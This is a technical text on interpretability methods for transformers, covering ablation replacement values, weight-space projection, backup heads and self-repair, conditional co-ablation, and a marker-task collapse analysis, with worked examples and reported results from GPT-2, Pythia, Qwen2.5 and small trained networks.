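Suppose a component outputs two numbers and later layers use only the second. The output is (1, 0) when the answer is 3 and (−1, 0) when the answer is 9. Only the first number changes with the answer, and later layers don't use it, so patching the whole output from one input to the other has no effect, as it should.

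Suppose only the direction (1, 1) is patched. The clean output (1, 0) and the corrupted output (−1, 0) differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along (1, 1) is (1, 1) itself. Adding it to the corrupted output gives (0, 1). The patch has changed the second number from 0 to 1, even though the clean and corrupted outputs differ only in the first. The final answer may therefore change as well, making the direction appear to carry the answer. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and reported examples in GPT-2 small.

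Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it includes some explanations that anyone would accept. They attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the claim that the problem is common, but the arithmetic of the small example is still correct. Comparing a patch of the direction with a patch of the whole output reveals the problem in that example. Patching whole heads and MLP layers largely avoids the problem, because the inserted vector is always one that the component produced on a real input.

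## Ways to remove a component

Every position in the residual stream holds a sum, so leaving a head out of the network amounts to setting its output to zero. The head may never produce a zero vector in normal use, however, and later layers can respond to one in odd ways. Researchers have therefore tried several replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the output to a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of inputs.
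- Resample ablation uses the head's output on another input, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation uses one fixed vector, chosen to keep the network's loss as low as possible.
- Projection removes the output along a few chosen directions and keeps the rest.

### One head, five replacements

Suppose a recall network has narrowed the answer down to 3 or 9, which are equally likely, and one head carries the information that decides between them. The head writes two numbers, (5, 5) when the answer is 3 and (5, −1) when it is 9, so its average output is (5, 2). Later layers use only the sum $z$ of the two numbers, normally 10 or 4, and turn it into the logit of 3 minus the logit of 9:

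$$D = \begin{cases} z - 6 & \text{if } z \ge 6,\\ 2(z-6) & \text{if } z < 6. \end{cases}$$

The intact network gets a difference of 4 or −4 and gives the right answer a probability of 98%. Its loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.018.

| Replacement | Vector | Sum $z$ | Difference $D$ | Average loss | Excess over optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | −12 | 6.000 | 5.307 |
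| Resample | (5, 5) or (5, −1) | 10 or 4 | 4 or −4 | 2.018 | 1.325 |
| Second number projected out | (5, 0) | 5 | −2 | 1.127 | 0.434 |
| Mean | (5, 2) | 7 | 1 | 0.813 | 0.120 |
| Optimal | (5, 1) | 6 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

Without the head's information, the network can at best give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.693. Losing that information therefore adds 0.693 − 0.018 = 0.675 to the loss, and the last column shows how much the replacement itself adds. Zero ablation adds the most because it removes the constant 5 along with the signal. Later layers then receive a sum far outside their usual range and give 9 a probability above 99.999%. Resampling always produces a sum that occurs in the intact network, but half the time it is the sum for the wrong answer. The sums 7 and 5 never occur in the intact network, and later layers slightly favor 3 when the sum is 7 and 9 when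 it is 5.

Accuracy would not reveal any of this, since it is 50% in every row if a tie counts as half. But the network always answers 9 after zero ablation and always answers 3 after mean ablation, so even a perfectly systematic error may depend on the replacement value.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use "deletion" for the loss of information and "spoofing" for the effect of a misleading replacement. They proved that no replacement unrelated to the input can do less damage than the optimal constant, because such a replacement is either a constant or a random draw among constants, and a random draw cannot have a lower average loss than the best constant. The mean would be the best constant if later layers responded linearly to the head and the loss were a squared error. Otherwise, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

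### How much the choice matters in GPT-2

Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. They measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The replacement fits well with the rest of the network's activations, but it can carry information about the original sentence.

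| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this damage (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the inserted zeros rather than the loss of the component. The low rank correlation matters more for locating a circuit, because it means zero ablation ranks the components' importance noticeably differently.

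The choice of removal method also affects judgements of whole circuits. With circuits of 1,000 connections, replacing everything else with optimal constants did 62% less damage than replacing it with means, and 88% less than resampling it. Li and Janson compared the circuit that earlier researchers had traced by hand with the best circuit of the same size. Under optimal ablation, keeping only the best circuit did 29% less damage than keeping only the hand-traced one. Under the other methods, even circuits smaller than the hand-traced one did 84% to 85% less damage. They take this as evidence that the older methods are misleading, because the hand-traced circuit should contain most of the important parts. That argument assumes the hand-traced circuit is nearly right, which is partly what such a test is meant to check.

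Optimal ablation may have no neutral constant to substitute for a component that always carries a definite signal. Li and Janson also warn that the trained constants may activate a mechanism that the intact network did not rely on. The constants depend on which other parts the researcher removes, so the method does not combine with ACDC, which would have to train new constants for every connection it tests.

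Another way to get a neutral value is to train the network with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, so that later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. Li and Janson point out that this changes the network under study. It encourages several components to do the same job, which makes the behaviour harder to locate.

### Six choices in one ablation

The replacement value is only one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify. A researcher also has to decide:

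- how finely to divide the network, for instance into heads or into single neurons;
- whether to change a component's whole output, one connection, or one complete path from input to output;
- at which token positions to make the change;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

The way components are removed affects a circuit's faithfulness score, the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit preserves. The hand-traced circuit in GPT-2 small originally scored 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, while resampling activations instead of using means lowered it, as did treating all token positions alike. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Using more examples to compute the means raised the score steadily, although it doesn't change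 the circuit.

The score also depended on whether results were averaged across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 9, and the circuit's are 2 and 7.2. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 92%, while calculating a percentage for each prompt (200% and 80%) and then averaging gives 140%. Scores in GPT-2 small varied so much between prompts that Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

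Some of these differences arise because the methods remove different information. Mean and resample ablation remove information that varies across the reference inputs and keep information that is constant. In the running example, suppose the reference set contains the same list with each of its four letters as the query. The induction head's mean output is then an equal mixture of 2, 3, 9 and 1, so the ablated network is still right 25% of the time. If the reference set contains random lists instead, the mean is a mixture of all ten digits, and the network is right 10% of the time.

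Position information is a similar case. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling leaves this information intact, while zero ablation destroys it. One compiled Tracr network computes the share of tokens so far that are the letter x, and its attention head uses one connection only to get position information. Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, which explains ACDC's poor result on this network with corrupted activations. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuits of this network and a second one as the connections that matter under resampling. ACDC and two other search methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

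The same thing could easily happen in a recall network, because the previous-token head relies on positions. A component that supplied only position information would seem unnecessary if the researcher resampled its output at the same positions, which keeps that information, and essential if the researcher zeroed it, which removes the information. Both results would be correct, so the researcher has to decide whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

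### What later studies use

Researchers have not settled on one method. For their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues replaced a component's output with outputs from fixed counterfactual inputs, because the component then takes only values it would really produce. They used mean and optimal ablation as baselines. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* used means because later normalisation steps and components have adjusted to a head's average output, which acts as a constant. It averaged over positions as well as prompts, which also removes position information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still used zero ablation for its main measurements, but called zero an arbitrary value and repeated the main experiments with means.

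The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the removed components. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit and replaced the outputs of everything else. The original prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled outputs. The higher figure is weak evidence for the circuit, because zeroing also removes components that normally suppress the predicted token. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits appeared to work slightly better on the band of inputs they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation.

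*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the damage from removing each one alone, to find heads that act as backups for others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.60 when the removed head's output was replaced with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values and 0.75 with means. The researchers' proposed method, which takes other removals into account, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 whichever replacement they used. A better-designed experiment can therefore make the results depend less on the choice of replacement.

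Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Removing a group of heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every test question, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros, means or values specific to each input.

### Removing directions from the weights

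All the replacements so far change activations while the network runs. Weight-space ablation changes the weights instead. An attention head adds $W a(x)$ to the residual stream, where $W$ is its output matrix and $a(x)$ is the weighted average of value vectors that it has gathered on input $x$. Let $u$ be a direction of length one. Khemais replaces $W$ by $W(I - uu^\top)$, which changes the head's contribution by

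$$W a(x) - W(I - uu^\top)\,a(x) = W u u^\top a(x) = (Wu)\,\langle u, a(x)\rangle .$$

The edit deletes exactly one term, the vector $Wu$ scaled by how much of $a(x)$ lies along $u$. Removing several mutually orthogonal directions deletes one such term per direction.

For the invented head, let $W$ be the identity matrix and $u = (0, 1)$. The edit removes (0, 5) when the answer is 3 and (0, −1) when it is 9, so the head writes (5, 0) in both cases. This is the projection in the first table. It keeps the constant 5 but removes everything along $u$, including the average of 2, so it works like zero ablation in that direction only.

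To find the directions, Khemais runs the network on 32 matched pairs of inputs. The two inputs in each pair need the same answer but reach it through opposite branches of a conditional rule. For each pair, he subtracts the component's activation on one input from its activation on the other at the last two positions, which gives 64 difference vectors. This cancels whatever the two inputs have in common. A singular value decomposition then finds the direction that accounts for the most of these vectors' total squared length, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. Khemais keeps the fewest directions that account for 90% of the total, with a limit of four for a head and eight for an MLP layer.

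If three pairs give the differences (0, 6), (1, 6) and (−1, 6), their squared lengths add up to 110, with 108 along (0, 1) and 2 along (1, 0). The first direction accounts for 98% of the total, so one direction is enough. Khemais removed four to six directions in total from each of the five networks he analysed. For an MLP layer, he applies the projection to the output side of the layer's last matrix, so in that case the directions are in the residual stream.

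Removing only a few directions can still damage more than the intended behavior. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* deleted two directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the final matrix. In six models, this destroyed 82% to 96% of the advantage on repeated random tokens, while deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. But the loss on ordinary text also rose considerably, so the deletion had damaged more than copying. In a seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, deleting random pairs of directions destroyed 60% to 98% of the advantage, so the experiment could not show anything specific about the chosen pair.

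### Editing the weights or the activations

For a single component, editing the weights and editing the activations give the same result. Let $P$ be the projection onto the removed directions:

1. The network computes $a(x)$ before it applies $W$, so editing $W$ leaves $a(x)$ unchanged.
2. Since $\big(W(I-P)\big)a(x) = W\big((I-P)a(x)\big)$, both edits add the same vector to the stream, and every later component receives the same input.

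The activation edit has to apply at every position, as the weight edit does. The argument also applies only to removing a single component. When a researcher removes several, removing an early one changes the activations of later ones, so values saved from the intact run no longer match those the edited network computes.

Khemais checked the result on five small recall networks with 400 new inputs each, comparing the difference between the logits of two candidate answers under both edits. The median gap between the edits was at most about one millionth of a logit and the largest was 7.7 millionths, which is rounding error when the logit differences themselves had median sizes of 3.9 to 8.5. In a sixth network, trained on a different recall task, the largest gap was 3.8 millionths.

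The weight and activation edits use the same directions and share any error in them, so their agreement is not evidence that the directions were well chosen. When Khemais estimated the directions for the activation edit from different data, the median gap between the two edits rose to as much as 0.69 logits and the largest to 6.6. Estimates from 32 pairs can therefore vary enough to matter.

### What to report

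An ablation result is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the replacement value, the inputs used to compute it and the positions where it was applied. For a projection, the reader also needs the number of directions removed, the data used to find them and the effect of removing the same number of random directions. If the experiment removed several components, the report should state whether the network recomputed the later ones after the earlier ones were removed.

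A report should describe the outcome in similar detail, for example: "At each of the nine positions, we replaced the head's output with its mean at that position over 1,000 random lists. Accuracy fell from 100% to 26%, and nearly all wrong answers were other values from the list. Removing any other head in the layer lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points." These invented figures would suggest that, without the head, the recall network can no longer match the query to its key but still restricts its answers to values from the list.

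Small networks take little compute to run, so a component can be tested with at least two replacements. If zero ablation ruins recall and mean ablation does not, recall probably depends on the head's constant output and not on the part that varies with the input. If both ruin it, the wrong answers under each are worth comparing, because the replacement itself may have produced them.

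## Gradual loss of accuracy and backup components

Removing a head can have almost no effect on accuracy even if the head takes part in every lookup the network performs. Several heads may do the same thing, so the rest still do it after one is removed. A backup component may do little in the intact network and take over only after the removal. Or later layers may respond to their changed input in a way that partly restores the answer, although no component has taken over the removed head's function.

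Accuracy usually degrades once enough components are removed. This decline is weak evidence about the effects of the first few removals, and quite different causes can produce the same accuracy curve.

### An example with three heads

Suppose network A has three induction heads, each adding 4 to the logit of the right value. The rest of the network adds nothing to that logit but gives the strongest wrong value a logit of −1, 3, 5 or 7, each on a quarter of the inputs. The network answers correctly whenever the heads' total exceeds the wrong value's logit.

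In network B, the three heads sit in successive layers. The first writes 12, and the other two write nothing when the stream already contains an answer. Removing the first head makes the second write 8, and removing both makes the third write 4.

| Heads removed | What the heads write in A | What the heads write in B | Total | Average lead over the wrong value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
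| None | 4, 4, 4 | 12, 0, 0 | 12 | 8.5 | 100% |
| First | 0, 4, 4 | 0, 8, 0 | 8 | 4.5 | 100% |
| First and second | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −3.5 | 25% |

The first removal lowers the lead by 4, but accuracy stays at 100%. After the second removal, the wrong answers are whichever values the rest of the network scores highest, and these differ from input to input. The two networks have identical curves, but removing only the second head lowers the lead by 4 in A and changes nothing in B.

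Normalisation can hide part of the loss in either network. If removing the first head makes the final stream a fifth shorter, the last normalisation step divides by a smaller number and multiplies every logit by 1.25, so a lead of 4.5 becomes 5.6. Because all the logits are scaled equally, this doesn't change which answer ranks first. Earlier normalisation steps can turn a wrong answer into a right one, since they alter what later heads and MLP layers compute.

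### Spare heads in small trained networks

Singh and colleagues trained an image-labelling network with eight heads in its second layer, all of which attended more to the right label than to the wrong one. Removing any one head except the strongest made almost no difference. Removing the strongest left accuracy at about 98%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels. Based on these removals alone, seven of the heads seem useless and the eighth nearly so.

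The researchers then kept one second-layer head at a time and removed the others. The strongest head alone also reached about 98% accuracy, and several others did well alone. The more a head attended to the right label in the intact network, the better it did alone. Singh and colleagues therefore warn that removing heads one at a time can lead researchers to dismiss parts that perform the function.

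These spare heads resemble those in network A. Heads in the same layer all read the same residual stream, so removing one cannot cause another to start working. In this network, only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after the heads.

The network can also learn the task with only one induction head. When the researchers trained it from the same starting weights with a single second-layer head active, it reached near-perfect training accuracy whichever head they chose, but more slowly than with all eight. The extra heads seem to speed up learning and then remain in the trained network. The training procedure did not include dropout or anything else that would encourage duplication.

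The first layer also had backup heads. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, and each alone was enough to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. The connections between these heads and the induction heads were many-to-many, so the network had no separate pairs of heads to remove as units.

Xu measured a similar pattern in the 51-million-parameter model that retrieves a code word, though removing one of the heads caused a larger loss. At training step 4,000 the model scored 0.84. Removing each of the four retrieval heads alone left 0.83, 0.81, 0.77 and 0.60, while removing all four left 0.15. The single losses add up to 0.37 and the joint loss is 0.69, so the interaction between the heads accounts for almost half of the joint loss. Removing all 16 heads in that layer left 0.13, only slightly less than removing the four. Because the model has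 seven further layers, these results do not show whether the four heads share the work as in A or whether later components also compensate.

Removing heads can also improve accuracy. Removing four other heads from the same layer left the ordinary score unchanged but raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.34 on a harder test with longer gaps and distracting tokens.

### How far the pattern extends in pretrained models

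*The Communication Map of a Transformer* removed 30 heads from GPT-2 small, then ran similar removals on five more models. In each model, the researchers chose a group of heads in which some write to the directions that others read from. They also removed only the five heads that attended most strongly to the token an induction head should copy. The table shows how much of the copying gain (the model's advantage on repeated random tokens) was lost in each removal.

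| Model | Five induction heads | Group without those five | Whole group | Heads in group | As many random heads from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 30 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 47 | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 184 | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 32 | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 25 | 6.9% |
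| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 443 | 2.9% |

Removing the five heads that look most like induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, depending on the model. The highest figure, from GPT-Neo, deserves little weight because random removals in that model are almost as destructive. The next highest is 60.8%. The researchers give a control for the five-head removal only in GPT-2 small, where removing random sets of five heads from the same layers destroyed a median of 0.5% of the gain and at most 1.4%. In GPT-2 medium and large, copying remained nearly intact after the five heads were removed.

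In the GPT-2 small group, removing heads separately can greatly understate their combined effect. Removing the main previous-token head alone destroyed 1.9% of the gain. Removing the 24 other heads that were not among the five destroyed 13.5%, though removing one of their random control sets destroyed more. Removing all 25 heads together destroyed 72.9%, nearly five times the sum of the separate losses. The previous-token head therefore seems dispensable only when the other 24 are present.

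Removing two groups of heads together can also do less damage than the sum of their separate effects. Removing the five induction heads caused a 60.8% loss and removing the other 25 caused a 72.9% loss, a sum of 133.7%, but removing both groups caused a loss of only 94.7%. Heads that work in sequence would produce this result, because disrupting a sequence at two points does little more harm than disrupting it at one.

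Xu removed previous-token and induction heads together from a 124-million-parameter model trained on web text. The model predicted the right token on 16.1% of synthetic induction sequences, and removing six heads, three of each kind, reduced this to 0.85%. Removing random heads from the same layers reduced it to 10.6%. Removing a single induction head lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and removing a single previous-token head lowered it by at most one. Accuracy came near zero only when the heads were removed together. The 16.1% baseline was low, and baselines in Xu's three larger models were lower still, at 4.05% for Pythia 1B, 1.00% for OLMo 1B and 4.80% for OLMoE. On the 2,000 test sequences, a drop from 1.00% to zero is a change in 20 answers.

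### Pythia and Qwen2.5

The number of heads that share a task differs greatly between model families. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed heads in greedy order until a model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. The induction task was to predict B after a random sequence that contained A B and ended in A.

| Model | Removals needed for 80% damage |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 |
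| Pythia-6.9B | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 |

Pythia-160M could not do this task, so it had no circuit to measure. It did benefit from repetition in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, where a whole block of 128 tokens repeated. Whether a model has an induction circuit can therefore depend on the test.

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention. Every head in Pythia has its own key and value matrices, but in Qwen2.5 six or seven heads share one pair, which makes that pair a bottleneck. Two other tasks showed the same contrast. Disrupting the model's ability to name the recipient in a sentence took 1 removal in Qwen2.5 and 2 to 5 in Pythia, and disrupting factual recall took 1 in Qwen2.5 and 4 to 135 in Pythia.

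The explanation is plausible but hard to establish from these models, because they also differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure. Venkatesh notes that a proper test would need matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. The counts may not be comparable either. If one removal in Qwen2.5 disables a shared value matrix, it affects up to seven heads, so six removals in the 7B model could affect 42 heads, more than the 28 removed from Pythia-6.9B.

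Removing more heads also causes gradual losses in other models. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave four transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters prompts in which one token recurred many times, each time followed by different random tokens. This is recall with a single key and many values. They removed the top 1, 10, 50 and 100 induction heads and measured the average probability the model gave to the tokens that had followed the repeated one. This probability fell more than it did after removing random heads in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and number of heads, most clearly with 50 or 100 heads removed. The median extra drop was only 0.000035, partly because the prompt allows many continuations, so each starts with a low probability.

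### Self-repair

The removals so far do not show whether the surviving heads were already working or started only afterwards. When a network compensates for a removal during the same run, without retraining, researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues called it the Hydra effect in 2023, after the mythical creature that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

The best-documented case is GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John, where it has to name the recipient. Three heads, called name movers, copy the name to the output, and eight others are known backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference between the two names only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backups alone lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67).

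Direct contributions to the logit difference show where the compensation came from.

| Heads | Intact network | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads 1.17, so the known backups account for only about half of the compensation. The other heads had, on balance, pushed against the right answer and then stopped doing so. Some of this may come from copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers already predict. Such a head lowers the logit less when the earlier prediction is weaker.

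To test whether the backups' response matters, the researchers removed the name movers again but held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact network. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. When the researchers instead scaled the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output rose steadily, reaching 15% above normal at full removal. The output of random heads hardly changed in size.

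### Conditional co-ablation

Finding a backup in an intact network is difficult because it can look exactly like an irrelevant component. Let $q$ be 1 when a main head is present and 0 when it is gone, let $b$ be the output of a backup, normally 1, and let the logit of the right answer be

$$q + (1-q)\,b .$$

While $q = 1$, removing the backup does not change the logit, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, so gradient-based methods miss the backup too. Once $q = 0$, removing it lowers the logit from 1 to 0.

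*Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore measures each candidate twice, with the main heads present and with them removed:

1. Run the intact network and save its logits $z_\varnothing$ and output probabilities $p$.
2. Remove each candidate $u$ alone and save the logits $z_u$.
3. Remove the chosen set of main heads $S$ together and save $z_S$.
4. With $S$ still removed, remove each candidate as well and save $z_{S \cup u}$.
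5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown:

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - E(z_\varnothing - z_u), \qquad E(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2 .$$

Here $v_i$ is the change in the logit of token $i$ and $\bar v$ is the average change, weighted by $p$. $E$ is the variance of the logit changes, averaged over the prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change $E$, just as it does not change the probabilities.

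If $S$ is a single head, the difference between the two logit changes is the interaction between that head and the candidate. If $S$ is larger, the difference is the sum of all the interactions that link the candidate to members of $S$. The method obtains this sum without testing every subset. It requires 20 runs per prompt for a network with ten components and one main head.

In the invented example, the second head's effect on the lead in network A, measured in logits, is 4 whether or not the first head is present. In network B, the effect grows from 0 to 4 when the first head is removed. Unlike the accuracy curve, the method can therefore distinguish a true backup from a head that was working all along. It would miss the third head in B, though, because that head stays inactive until both the first and second heads are removed.

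On the name task, the method scored 0.94 at ranking the known backups above other heads, where chance is 0.5. The best gradient method applied to the intact network scored 0.67. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers scored 0.76, so much of the benefit comes from subtracting the effect a head already had. The result also depended on which heads were removed, since the score fell to about 0.40 after removing other sets of three that did similar damage.

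The ranking scored 0.94, but its top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups, and its top 20 included about six. A simpler measure, how much a head's direct contribution to the right name grew, scored 0.97. However, it requires knowing the two possible answers, and it resembles the method earlier researchers used to identify the backups.

Normalisation did not produce the result. When the researchers fixed the normalisation divisors at their values from the intact model, the backups kept about 81% of their growth and the score rose to 0.98. The average growth of the other heads turned negative, so rescaling had been making heads in general look slightly more important after the removal.

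Evidence from other behaviours is weaker. The researchers compared the ranking with how much each head actually contributed to the repair, for four sets of main heads with three kinds of prompt each. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

They also removed the four strongest induction heads from each of eight other models, then ten more heads chosen by the method. In every model, this did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing ten random heads after the first four. But in three models, removing the ten next-strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the method's ten, and in three models so did removing the ten heads with the largest effects when removed alone. One likely reason is that many spare induction heads are already active in the intact network, as in network A, so ordinary measurements can find them.

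### Reading a flat ablation curve

A flat curve shows that the remaining network is sufficient for the test, given the inputs, measure and replacement values used, but not that the removed heads were unused. In Singh's network, removing the strongest head had little effect on performance, even though that head could do nearly the whole task alone.

Accuracy can stay at 100% while the logit difference shrinks, so it helps to plot both. Removing heads in order of their individual effects, largest first, leaves backups until late because their individual effects are close to zero. A greedy search that remeasures the remaining heads after each removal can find a backup once its main head is gone.

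Accuracy can stay flat and then drop suddenly even when the last head removed was not special. In network A, the second removal halves accuracy no matter which two heads are removed. Removing the same heads in a different order, or keeping one head and removing the rest, would show that the last head was not special.

In a small recall network, a researcher can keep the results from depending on the order of removal by removing every combination of components in turn. If also removing a particular head never lowers accuracy or the logit difference, whichever other components are already gone, the network does not need that head for the task under the chosen replacement. Removing ten components one after another tests only ten of the 1,023 combinations, so a flat curve leaves the other 1,013 untested.

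## Collapse and dissociation in the marker task

In Khemais's marker task, a special token specifies how the network should read the queried symbol before looking it up, and each misreading produces one predictable wrong answer.

### Two ways to read the query

Each input has eight tokens: three key-value pairs made from a set of eight symbols, then a marker, written here as plus or minus, then a displayed symbol. After a plus, the displayed symbol is the key, but after a minus it is a stand-in that the network has to map to the key before looking up the value. The stand-ins follow a fixed relabelling in which no symbol stands for itself. The pairs change with each input, but the relabelling stays the same and never appears in the input, so the network has to memorise it.

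Khemais drew the relabelling at random. For a simpler example, suppose the symbols are the letters A to H and each letter's stand-in is the next letter, with A standing in for H.

| Input | Correct key | Right answer | Key if misread | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B F C H D A + C | C | H | B | F |
| B F C H D A − D | C | H | D | A |

These inputs form a matched pair because both need the value of C. Khemais uses "literal reading" to mean looking up the displayed symbol itself, and "inverted reading" to mean undoing the relabelling before the lookup. The literal reading is right after a plus sign and wrong after a minus sign.

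To answer F or A, the network must still find a key in the list and copy the value beside it. A network that makes only these mistakes can therefore still look up values but no longer uses the marker. Khemais measured the mistakes on inputs where the misreading gives a specific token other than the right answer. In the example, the misread key must therefore be in the list.

### Five networks and their carriers

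Khemais trained five four-layer transformers with 64-dimensional vectors. Each layer had four attention heads and an MLP. He analysed only networks that reached at least 95% accuracy with both markers. All five used the same relabelling, so only the training differed. The networks had no normalisation before the final matrix, so the difference between two logits was exactly the sum of the components' contributions to it.

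Each network had 20 candidate components, five in each of four layers. Khemais patched each component from one input of a matched pair into the other and measured what fraction of the difference between the literal and inverted readings it transferred. A component counted as a carrier if this fraction averaged at least 0.25 over eight pairs. Each network had two to four carriers, two of them in the earliest layer that had any.

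He then removed carriers by weight-space ablation. The main comparison used nested sets: the strongest carrier in that earliest layer, all carriers in that layer, and all carriers in the network.

### When an ablation makes the two inputs agree

The margin of an input is the logit of its literal answer minus the logit of its inverted answer. In the example, the margin is the logit of H minus the logit of F for "+ C", and the logit of A minus the logit of H for "− D". An intact network has a positive margin $g_+$ after a plus sign and a negative margin $g_-$ after a minus sign.

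Removing some carriers subtracts an amount $q_+$ from the first margin and $q_-$ from the second. To see when the results agree, take averages and differences:

$$\bar g = \frac{g_+ + g_-}{2}, \qquad \bar q = \frac{q_+ + q_-}{2}, \qquad \Psi = (g_+ - g_-) - (q_+ - q_-).$$

Here $\bar g$ is the mean margin of the intact pair, $\bar q$ is the mean amount removed, and $\Psi$ is the difference between the two margins that remains after the removal. The new margins are then

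$$g_+ - q_+ = \bar g - \bar q + \tfrac{1}{2}\Psi, \qquad g_- - q_- = \bar g - \bar q - \tfrac{1}{2}\Psi .$$

Both margins equal the mean margin $\bar g$ exactly when $\bar q = 0$ and $\Psi = 0$, which is Khemais's collapse criterion. The first condition means that the removal lowers one margin by as much as it raises the other. The second means that nothing outside the removed carriers still distinguishes the two inputs.

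Suppose that the margins are 5 and −3, so that their mean is 1 and their difference is 8.

| Amounts removed | $\bar q$ | $\Psi$ | Margins left | Reading used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | Literal on both |
| 7 and −1 | 3 | 0 | −2 and −2 | Inverted on both |
| 2 and −6 | −2 | 0 | 3 and 3 | Literal on both |
| 4.3 and −3.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.7 and 0.9 | Literal on both |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 6 | 4 and −2 | Correct on both |

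Removing 4 and −4 meets the criterion. The network still answers the plus input correctly but now gets the minus input wrong. Removing 7 and −1 also makes the margins equal, but it lowers their mean by 3, which puts the network on the opposite branch. Two removals that both meet the criterion always leave the network on the same branch, because they leave the pair at the same mean margin, which depends only on the intact network.

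A removal can easily be asymmetric by accident. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, split a component's values on a matched pair into a midpoint, which the two inputs share, and a contrast, which distinguishes them. A component that contributes 7 on the plus input and −1 on the minus input has a midpoint of 3. Zeroing the component removes the midpoint along with the contrast. Since 0 is much closer to −1 than to 7, both inputs then get a value closer to the minus input's, and the network uses the inverted reading on both. Replacing the component's output with 3 on both inputs would instead remove 4 from the plus input and −4 from the minus input, leaving the margins at 1. Khemais's projection is likewise symmetric only if the midpoint along the removed directions has no effect on the margin.

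### What the ablations did

Khemais tested two or three nested sets in each network. The table shows the highest rate of each systematic mistake he obtained with them. The intact networks he checked made neither mistake on these inputs.

| Network | Directions in all carriers | Inverted reading after plus | Literal reading after minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 2 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Seed 11 | 6 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
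| Seed 22 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Seed 33 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Seed 44 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.977 |

Khemais describes four of the five networks as collapsing onto one reading and not the other. That fits instance 2 and seed 33, but in seeds 11 and 22 no tested set produced either mistake even half the time, so "partial collapse" would be a better description. A high rate in the table is not enough to show a collapse, because the network must also still answer correctly after the other marker.

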